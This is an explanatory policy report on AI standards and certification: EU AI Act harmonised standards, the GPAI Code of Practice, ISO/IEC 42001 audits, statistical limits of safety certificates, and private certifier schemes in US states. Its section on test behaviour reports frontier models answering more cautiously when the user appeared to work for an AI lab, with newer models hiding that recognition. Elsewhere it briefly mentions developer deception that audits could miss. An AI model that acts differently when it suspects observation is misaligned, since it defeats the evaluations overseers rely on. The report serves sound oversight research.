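The Commission considered accepting the existing standard ISO/IEC 42001, which could have saved time, but decided it was unsuitable, partly because ISO and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes losing a contract. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risk well in ISO's sense while its product treated job applicants unfairly. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft European standard defined quality as compliance with the AI Act's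 obligations. The draft also had an annex showing how its structure matched ISO/IEC 42001, so companies already using that standard could reuse some of their work.

### Presumption of conformity

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators take it to meet the legal duties the standard covers. For example, Article 17 of the AI Act requires a company that sells high-risk recruitment software to have a quality management system. If the company follows EN 18286, a regulator must assume that it complies with Article 17 unless there is evidence otherwise. The company can design its own system instead, but it must then persuade the regulator that the system satisfies the law.

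This makes a harmonised standard hard to refuse in practice, even though it is legally voluntary. Most companies would rather follow a published text than argue about what a statute means, and a small company may not be able to afford the lawyers to do so.

The presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, so EN 18286 had no legal effect for its first three months. The presumption also applies only to the duties that the standard covers. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that companies using EN 18286 get a presumption for Article 17, which means they get none for the Act's requirements on accuracy, training data or human oversight. JTC 21 hasn't finished the standards for those requirements.

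### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Some of the delay came from the quality of the drafts. About a dozen officials reviewed them in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

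The main duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The first harmonised standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, so under the original dates companies would have had to comply for ten weeks without any standard that gave them a presumption of conformity.

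The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives two main reasons for the postponement of more than a year. Standards and other guidance were lacking, as the private committee writing the standards had missed its deadlines, and national governments were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Businesses had also complained about the Act's cost, and the same law simplified several duties that had nothing to do with standards.

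The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. This would have given the committee even more influence, because further delays could have postponed the duties again. The final law sets fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension.

The new timetable looks achievable but tight. CEN and CENELEC released JTC 21's draft risk management standard, probably the most important one for safety, for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). EN 18286 took about a year to get from that stage to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be published there around May 2027, leaving companies about seven months to adopt it.

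### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models started in August 2025, but the Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for them. It relies instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply.

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the Code and appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead it. About a thousand participants contributed, including model developers, researchers and civil society groups. The work ran from September 2024 to July 2025. It finished two months late but took less than a quarter of the time that EN 18286 needed, partly because the experts had no national bodies to ballot. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes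 as posing "systemic risk".

A developer can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Code gives no presumption of conformity. The Digital Omnibus makes this explicit, and for that reason it removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The lack of a presumption may not matter much day to day, since the Commission enforces these duties itself and has judged the Code adequate. In a dispute, though, a developer that had followed the Code would have a good argument but no legal presumption in its favour. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

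### One measure, step by step

Measure 8.1 of the Code concerns who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four responsibilities that a developer must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code also describes one way of allocating them that the AI Office will accept.

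Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Its board assigns a risk committee to oversee how the company manages this danger. The head of research becomes the risk owner, responsible for reducing the risk and leading the response if something goes wrong. A chief risk officer supports and monitors this work. That officer can't also run research or product development, because someone with a launch to deliver has a reason to play down problems. The internal audit team checks whether the arrangement works and reports to the board.

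The developer then describes the arrangement, which might take only a page or two, in its Safety and Security Framework, the main document that the Code requires, and gives the AI Office a copy. Under Measure 8.2 the developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. An official could check much of this from an organisation chart and a budget. Even so, the Commission's publication identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it.

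These requirements could help, because a risk officer with no product to launch is more likely to object to a dangerous release, and a named owner can't easily blame another team. But the measure doesn't limit how much help the model may give an attacker, so a developer could fill all four roles with excellent people, document everything and still release a dangerous model. Elsewhere the Code requires developers to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to justify their criteria, but it lets them choose the level.

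Most AI standards do not set a level of performance that a product must reach. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both cover how an organisation manages itself, and the NIST framework leaves risk tolerance to the user. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards has a criterion that requirements should apply to the product, not to the company's competence or resources. The first AI standard to pass that review is still about the company, because Article 17 of the EU AI Act itself requires a management system. China's required refusal rates for chatbots are among the few requirements that do set a level.

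One reason for this is that the lack of trusted tests makes performance rules difficult. Another is that committees need broad agreement. Competing companies can all accept a requirement to have a risk officer, but a maximum failure rate would keep some of their products off the market, and those companies would object.

### Should private committees make these decisions?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 about how the EU makes AI standards. It argued that large technology companies dominate the committee writing them and that the public can't see who is writing rules with legal effect. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the group wanted the same openness that people expect of lawmaking. It asked for the names of experts' employers, the interests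 that consultants represent, and the minutes of meetings.

ETUC, the trade union body that takes part in JTC 21, reports in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that all current projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. The committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else took part in a discussion without those people's consent. Its membership list gives the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The Commission told the group that it held no documents showing these affiliations either.

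It is less clear that industry dominates. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. That is some evidence against the charge, but outsiders can't check it against a list of employers, and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. Headcount may not be the best measure of influence either, because large companies can pay people to work on standards full-time. The Commission also argues that the work needs people who build AI systems, and that the strict conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude them. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't justify hiding their names.

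The main defence is that governments set the task and can reject the result. The Commission writes the request, reviews the drafts and decides whether to cite the standard. The European Parliament and national governments can then object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation. The Commission's account of its role has shifted somewhat. In a letter to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting.

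The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) largely accepted this defence. In a decision of 25 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of standards was meaningful. She also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Commission's refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 supports her view of the review, because a regulator that approved whatever industry wrote would probably have accepted that standard.

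If the Commission rejects a late standard, however, companies are left without one and the pressure to postpone the law grows. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" instead, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to, and would reconsider only if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. A credible plan to write them would make it easier for the Commission to reject a bad standard, and might also have hurried the committee.

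Mueller and Yoo accept that private standards bodies are vulnerable to capture by industry, but argue that they should be compared with real governments, not ideal ones, and that a democratic process often gives up speed and expertise for accountability. Companies lobby legislatures too, as they did over New York's audit requirement. But standards bodies don't have to be secretive. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core technical standards, has no formal membership and does much of its work on mailing lists that anyone can join. CEN and CENELEC could at least publish their experts' employers without changing how they draft.

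Industry influence may have more serious effects for AI agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act leaves a lot to developers' discretion, and that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the constraints on agents. The Act mostly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, but an agent can use new tools and act in situations its developer never tested. A standards committee would depend heavily on developers, who know most about these problems but also have the most to lose from strict limits.

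Greater openness would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 of the AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In its checklist, the Commission tells standards bodies not to interpret the law, and it mainly reviews whether a standard matches the legal text. If the standards don't set numerical levels, each company will have to decide, and a regulator or court could later overrule it. Parliament and the national governments could have set levels themselves, at least for narrow uses where good tests exist.

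## What does an AI safety certificate prove?

The best-known AI certificate confirms that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. Around 16 AI companies had the certificate by mid-2025, and the worldwide count had passed 100 by late January 2026. The certificate shows that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI, but it proves much less about how the company's models behave, because the auditors mostly look at procedures and records.

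### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit works

Suppose a company sells an AI system that drafts a bank's replies to its customers, and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It first proposes a scope, the activities and AI systems that the certificate will cover. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the scope can be narrow, since the certified "organisation" can be a single department. The company also writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it uses from the standard. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* lists 38 controls under nine objectives. One control is a process for assessing how a system affects people.

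Two other standards set the rules for the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces their clauses in a checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

In stage 1 the auditors read the company's documents, including its AI policy and risk assessment, and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, usually on site, they interview staff, watch people work and inspect records to check whether the company follows its own policies. If those policies require a named manager to approve every new release, the auditors might pick five releases and ask to see the approvals. Their report must include a disclaimer that they saw only a sample.

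The auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a "nonconformity", but may not recommend a specific solution. The company must correct any major nonconformity before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier makes a surveillance visit at least once each calendar year and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. Surveillance visits need not cover the whole management system. Between visits, the company has to report changes that could affect its management system. The examples in the rules include a new owner, new key staff and major changes to processes, but not a new model.

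### Rules for the certifiers

ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as a supplement to the general rules, and much of it concerns the auditors' competence. Each auditor needs at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, at least a year's experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. The certifier may not advise a client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits. It may not outsource the audit. An annex gives the method for calculating how long the audit must take.

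Few people have much experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits yet. An audit team leader should normally have taken part in three of them, but until 2027 three information security audits will do instead. Britain's national accreditation service accredited its first certifier for the standard, the British Standards Institution, only in January 2026, two years after the standard came out.

These seem like reasonable rules for a management audit. An auditor with a year of AI experience can probably tell whether a company tests its models, but may not be able to tell whether the tests would catch a dangerous capability. Auditors may also not see everything, because a company can say its source code or raw data is too sensitive to share. The certifier must then decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

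### What the certificate leaves out

Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must state that it does not authorise the holder to label its products, processes or services. The company also can't put the certifier's mark on its packaging. The audit firm Linford & Co, which sells ISO 42001 certification, states in *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* that certification does not endorse any AI system, model or vendor. CEPA likewise says the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate, that Claude can't be misused or that Gemini is free from bias.

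A banking software company might decide that one wrong reply in fifty is acceptable, write down its reasons, monitor the error rate and pass its audit. A competitor whose software makes half as many mistakes could fail because it kept poor records. The audit gives the first company a reason to measure its errors, and its software may well improve as a result. But customers can't tell which product is better by checking which company is certified.

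A certificate's scope also limits what it proves. The one described in Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two of the company's many products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, matches its products to several security and privacy standards but not to ISO/IEC 42001. However, StackPosture, a website that tracks such credentials, had recorded an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for OpenAI as verified in June. OpenAI may well hold one, but a buyer should ask to see it and check which products it covers.

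Avani Desai, who runs the assurance firm Schellman, warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She was discussing the White House accord, which does not define who qualifies as an independent auditor. Schellman would gain from stricter rules on who can audit, but her warning applies equally to ISO certificates.

### Testing the system itself

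Some schemes examine the AI system as well as the paperwork. Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and released it as free software the following year. The original toolkit tests models that classify or score things, such as a system that approves loans. It measures whether results differ between groups of people, how well the model performs on altered inputs, and which factors influenced its decisions. The company using the toolkit also answers questions about its procedures. AI Verify produces a report with no pass mark, and Singapore does not promise that a tested system is free from risk or bias.

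Tests of generative AI need more tailoring. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined whole applications in their setting, not just the underlying models, and found that organisations often lacked suitable test data. Singapore has continued this work in a longer-running "sandbox". The pilot was small. Anyone can download the AI Verify toolkit, so it is hard to know how many companies use it.

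AIUC-1 is an American certification scheme for AI agents. Desai reports that the AICPA, an accountants' professional body, now offers it alongside SOC 2, a widely used examination of a company's security controls, and that the testers return every quarter. ISO surveillance visits take place only once a year.

None of these schemes was built for the companies that train frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of those companies. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust. The dates and costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

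| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions of one system | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, internal records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
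| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates for the top two levels depend on heavy investment soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Unlike an ISO certificate, this conclusion is about the system's behaviour, but it covers only one system for a short time.

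They also warn against judging a company by one model. A developer may have internal research models, versions for particular customers, and tools with more permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled and miss a riskier system used only by staff. A model tester can therefore approve a model without learning much about the company, and an ISO auditor who approves the company's procedures may not know how its models behave.

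Few companies have had an audit of this kind. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, and Miles Brundage and colleagues counted that review among the first audits at AAL-1, which they called the peak of current practice. Brundage and several of his co-authors work at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits but says the institute doesn't mainly intend to do audits itself.

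### How many tests would a safety certificate need?

Suppose a government wanted a certificate about behaviour, stating that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. A tester runs the system n times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

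(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean trials, the tester can say the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and below 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 trials to support the claim of 1 in 10,000. Computers can run trials quickly, but someone has to decide whether each answer was a failure. At a minute each, 30,000 answers would take one person 500 hours, and 3 billion would take about 5,700 years without a break. Another AI model could judge the answers, but it will make mistakes. If it misses half the failures, a test in which it finds none supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

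Even a low failure rate can mean many failures. If a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 1,000 daily failures. This might be tolerable if a failure is a wrong branch address, but not if it is usable advice on making a weapon. Aviation regulators set a limit of 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but they don't expect anyone to prove it by testing alone.

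### Why the arithmetic doesn't work for AI

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same afterwards. None of these assumptions is safe for a general-purpose model.

Independent trials are hard to produce because many test questions are variations on a few themes. In the experiment on wording by Stanovsky and colleagues, each model answered 3,200 prompts derived from just 160 requests. If a model had passed every prompt, the formula would put its failure rate below about 0.1%. But if versions of the same request tended to succeed or fail together, the test would amount to something closer to 160 trials, and the bound would rise to nearly 2%.

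Real use also differs from the test. The tester of the banking software can collect thousands of typical questions, but customers will ask about new products, write in other languages and paste in long documents. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative about settings that weren't tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that the problem grows as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a full system, and then several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

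The failure rate is misleading when a system has attackers, because they look for prompts that work rather than choosing them at random. By the same arithmetic, even an unskilled attacker who tried random prompts against a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 30,000 attempts. A skilled attacker would need far fewer attempts, and could then publish a prompt that works for everyone.

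Developers also keep changing their systems. They replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions, relax a filter or connect a new tool, and any of these can change how the system behaves. Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. Under the formula, a tester who had run 30,000 clean trials on one version would have to start again on the next.

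A model may also behave differently during a test. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

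The effects were small on average, but small effects matter when the claim is about rare failures. If a model that never fails under test fails in one real conversation in 1,000, its true failure rate is ten times the certified 1 in 10,000. More testing wouldn't reveal this, because the extra trials would also be tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, suggests sampling what a model does when it has no cues that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this won't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling real conversations would probably be a useful check on a certificate, but it would come too late to justify issuing one.

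### Could better statistics rescue the certificate?

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system stays below that rate. Neither tool needs access to the model's internals, so an outside body could repeat the test.

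Their example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. RoMA takes a photograph that the system classifies correctly and makes many altered copies, for example with glare or scratches on the lens. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), either directly or after a standard mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause a mistake. It can therefore estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. gRoMA repeats this for many photographs and averages the results.

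The authority can also divide the acceptable rate between hazards, weighting each by how often drivers encounter it. Suppose the limit is 1 in a billion per hour. If glare occurs in 1% of driving hours and the system has a 1 in a million chance of failing in such an hour, glare alone contributes 1 in 100 million, which is ten times the whole allowance. The developer would then know to fix how the system handles glare.

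There is some evidence that RoMA is accurate. On small networks of about 300 neurons, designed to prevent aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answer and took less than 16 minutes, while an exact calculation took hours. In a test on text with random typing errors, it was off by at most 0.17 percentage points. That is good accuracy for a system that fails about 5% of the time, but it is little evidence that RoMA can measure a failure rate of 1 in a billion, which is more than a million times smaller than the error.

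The certificate depends most on the extremes of the normal curve, where the curve is least reliable. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of a few thousand scores would contain nothing that far out. The scores could fit the curve well near the middle but depart from it at the extremes, and the usual statistical check would not detect this.

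The last step, which allows for chance in the choice of photographs, is also demanding. It uses a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of photographs needed is at least

n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

where δ is the acceptable failure rate and α is the chance that the certificate is wrong. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 1% chance of error, this gives about 230 million photographs, whereas counting clean trials would take about 46,000. For 1 in a billion it gives about 2.3 billion billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. A sharper formula would help a lot, but it would probably still require billions of photographs for the strictest limit.

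The braking example is a demonstration on paper, with no measured failure rate for a real car. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the method covers random disturbances but not attackers, and that the certificate lapses if conditions move outside the agreed range. They note that it works less well for language models, whose scores often don't follow a normal curve when the text changes. Levy and Perl require a new test after any significant update, which partly solves the problem of changing models, but a model that can recognise a test would defeat this method as easily as a simpler one.

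The proposal therefore suits narrow products such as brakes much better than frontier models. Its first stage could be useful more widely, because it would require a government to publish an acceptable failure rate before anyone could issue a certificate.

### Why buyers still ask for a process certificate

A bank that wants to buy the reply-drafting software can't inspect the vendor's offices or interview its staff, and neither can the vendor's other customers, but one audit can serve them all. DQS, a certifier, reports that customers and purchasing departments increasingly ask AI vendors for documented governance. Certifiers have an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the rapid growth in the number of certificates. A purchasing manager who chooses a certified vendor can also show the board the certificate if something goes wrong.

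The certificate shows the bank that the vendor has named people responsible for AI risks, keeps records, and has a procedure for handling complaints. These help after an incident, when the bank needs to reach someone and work out what happened. Customers can also use a supplier's certificate toward their own certification. Microsoft tells companies seeking certification that they can rely on Copilot's, although they still need an assessor to examine how they use Copilot.

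Some vendors find the work useful in itself. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards had given the company a structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy. The cost of auditors and consultants is a bigger burden for small vendors, particularly if they sell in Europe and also need to follow EN 18286. If large buyers insist on certificates, some small companies with good products will lose sales.

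A buyer can learn more by asking for the documents behind the certificate. Desai recommends finding out who did the assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. For the banking software, the scope and the statement of applicability would cover part of this. The bank would still have to ask for the vendor's error rates, or test the software on its own customers' questions.

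## Who should choose and pay the certifier?

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its own certifier. If it dislikes the result, it can hire a different one next time, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. The problem is old, but it matters more now that several US states and a bill in Congress would rely on private certifiers for much of AI oversight.

### Regulatory markets

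Hadfield and Clark, who first published their proposal in 2019, want governments to create a market in regulation itself. It would work in five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. This could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public's confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
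3. The law requires every developer to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Developers choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its clients, and can fine them or make them change their systems.
5. The government measures the results. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose testing justified high confidence that a model gave would-be terrorists no extra help. The experts would decide what "high confidence" meant and probably add more specific requirements as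 they learned.

Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, because the licence holds them all to the same quality. A regulator that found a cheaper way to keep accident rates down would win customers. Hadfield and Clark hope this will attract investment in new oversight tools, which they think governments are bad at developing. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer might meet all those countries' requirements through one set of tests, even if their governments had never agreed on common rules.

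This depends on the government noticing when quality slips. With self-driving cars, it can count crashes. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so the expert group would have to judge the testing methods directly, which would require the government to have much of the expertise it was hoping to buy.

The small number of developers is also a problem. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government can more easily watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government would save little effort by watching their regulators instead. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers would be too few to support a competitive market.

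### The lighter version in American bills

The version that has reached US legislatures is mostly voluntary and owes a lot to Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises his proposal, in which private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that opted in. In return, nobody could sue those developers for harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation, which calls the certifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the state sets the outcomes and the IVOs write the technical criteria. A developer that meets the criteria gets a seal of approval, which it loses if it stops meeting them.

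A developer has little reason to volunteer for certification unless it brings some benefit, and several bills try to make a certificate useful in court. Someone hurt by a product can often sue the company for negligence, but must show that it did not take reasonable care. A liability safe harbour gives a company some protection against such claims if it met a named standard or held a named certificate. That protection can be weak or strong. Suppose a user is injured because a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, and sues the developer, which holds a certificate covering that risk.

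- Under California's SB 813, meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general would have shielded the developer from liability.
- Under a bill in Ohio, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the user would have to prove otherwise.
- Under Connecticut's new law, the developer can show the court its certificate, and the court decides how much weight it deserves.

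In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, reports that SB 813 failed but expects similar bills to return. Weil also reports that Virginia has told a state commission to study the IVO model. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, is closer to what Hadfield and Clark want because its audits would be compulsory. The largest developers would have to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk, and the IVOs would report to federal overseers.

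Supporters of certification often compare it with financial auditing. A 2026 Fortune article supporting the FRONTIER Act predicts that checking AI systems will become a profession, as checking company accounts did. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball argues that if the law made Walmart publish its income but nobody audited the figures, investors would learn little, and he thinks the same is true of safety plans that nobody checks. This is a fair argument for having auditors, but it doesn't settle who should hire them, because companies generally choose and pay their financial auditors too.

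### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) contains the most advanced state scheme. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Participation is voluntary for developers.

An applicant must list the harms it wants to prevent and, for each risk, propose a definition of the acceptable level, a way to measure it, and a target. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme the government sets the outcomes, whereas in Connecticut the private body drafts them and the state approves the body. An earlier bill, which the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysed in April, would have had the department sign a memorandum with each IVO, fixing its scope and minimum auditing standards. The final Act has no memorandum and requires each IVO to establish its own minimum standards.

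The safe harbour lets a developer use its certificate as evidence only when a private person sues over an injury or damaged property, and only if the certificate covers the risk in question. A certificate covering self-harm wouldn't help if the chatbot's wiring advice caused a house fire. The developer can't use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. It also can't use it if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

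The Act does not stop a developer from choosing its IVO and paying the fee, though it requires applicants to have policies on conflicts of interest. An IVO must reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it opens. By then it may know how many developers signed up, but probably not how much a certificate helps in court, since injury cases can take years.

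### Would certifiers compete on leniency?

Weil's main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient IVO. IVOs that depend on repeat business have a reason to be lenient, so competition, which is supposed to improve the service, would lower the standard. Weil compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms selling securities chose which agency would rate them. He thinks a liability shield would make the problem worse, because a shielded developer need only do what earns the shield, even if some other precaution would reduce the risk more.

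A well-known counterexample is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil has two answers. First, UL started in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down, and it earned its reputation while it answered to them. Second, people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might electrocute, so they care about the mark. A cyberattack by a rogue AI model could harm a company that had never bought the model, and the model's customers have less reason to pay for that company's safety.

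Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can withdraw a licence. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argue that the power to grant and withdraw licences separates this model from self-regulation. They add that the IVO designs and runs the tests, and the developer has no control over them. Hadfield and Clark argue that rival regulators would also have a reason to expose cheats. They blame the rating agencies' failure partly on government, because the agencies had no formal oversight and the law protected them from liability for their errors.

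Weil thinks this reply defeats itself. He argues that catching lenient verifiers takes a public body that can second-guess their technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful companies, and that a government with such a body would have much less need for verifiers. This is a strong objection, but he overstates it. Checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it, and CAISI already has staff who test frontier models. The objection is more serious for Connecticut's consumer protection department, which has to run the state's pilot with whatever money is available.

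### Insurers as the referees

Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance and leaving the checking to the insurers. Insurers would have a reason to judge risk accurately, because they would pay the claims if they underestimated it and lose customers if they overestimated it. Before setting a price, an insurer would look at the computing power behind a model, its test results and how widely the developer planned to release it. A developer whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment. The government would only need to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, so officials would not need to know which models are safe.

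Insurers don't seem eager to cover AI risk. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, in Tech Policy Press, cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can't price the risk because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without making customers reduce it. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't price AI risk until the law is clear about who is liable.

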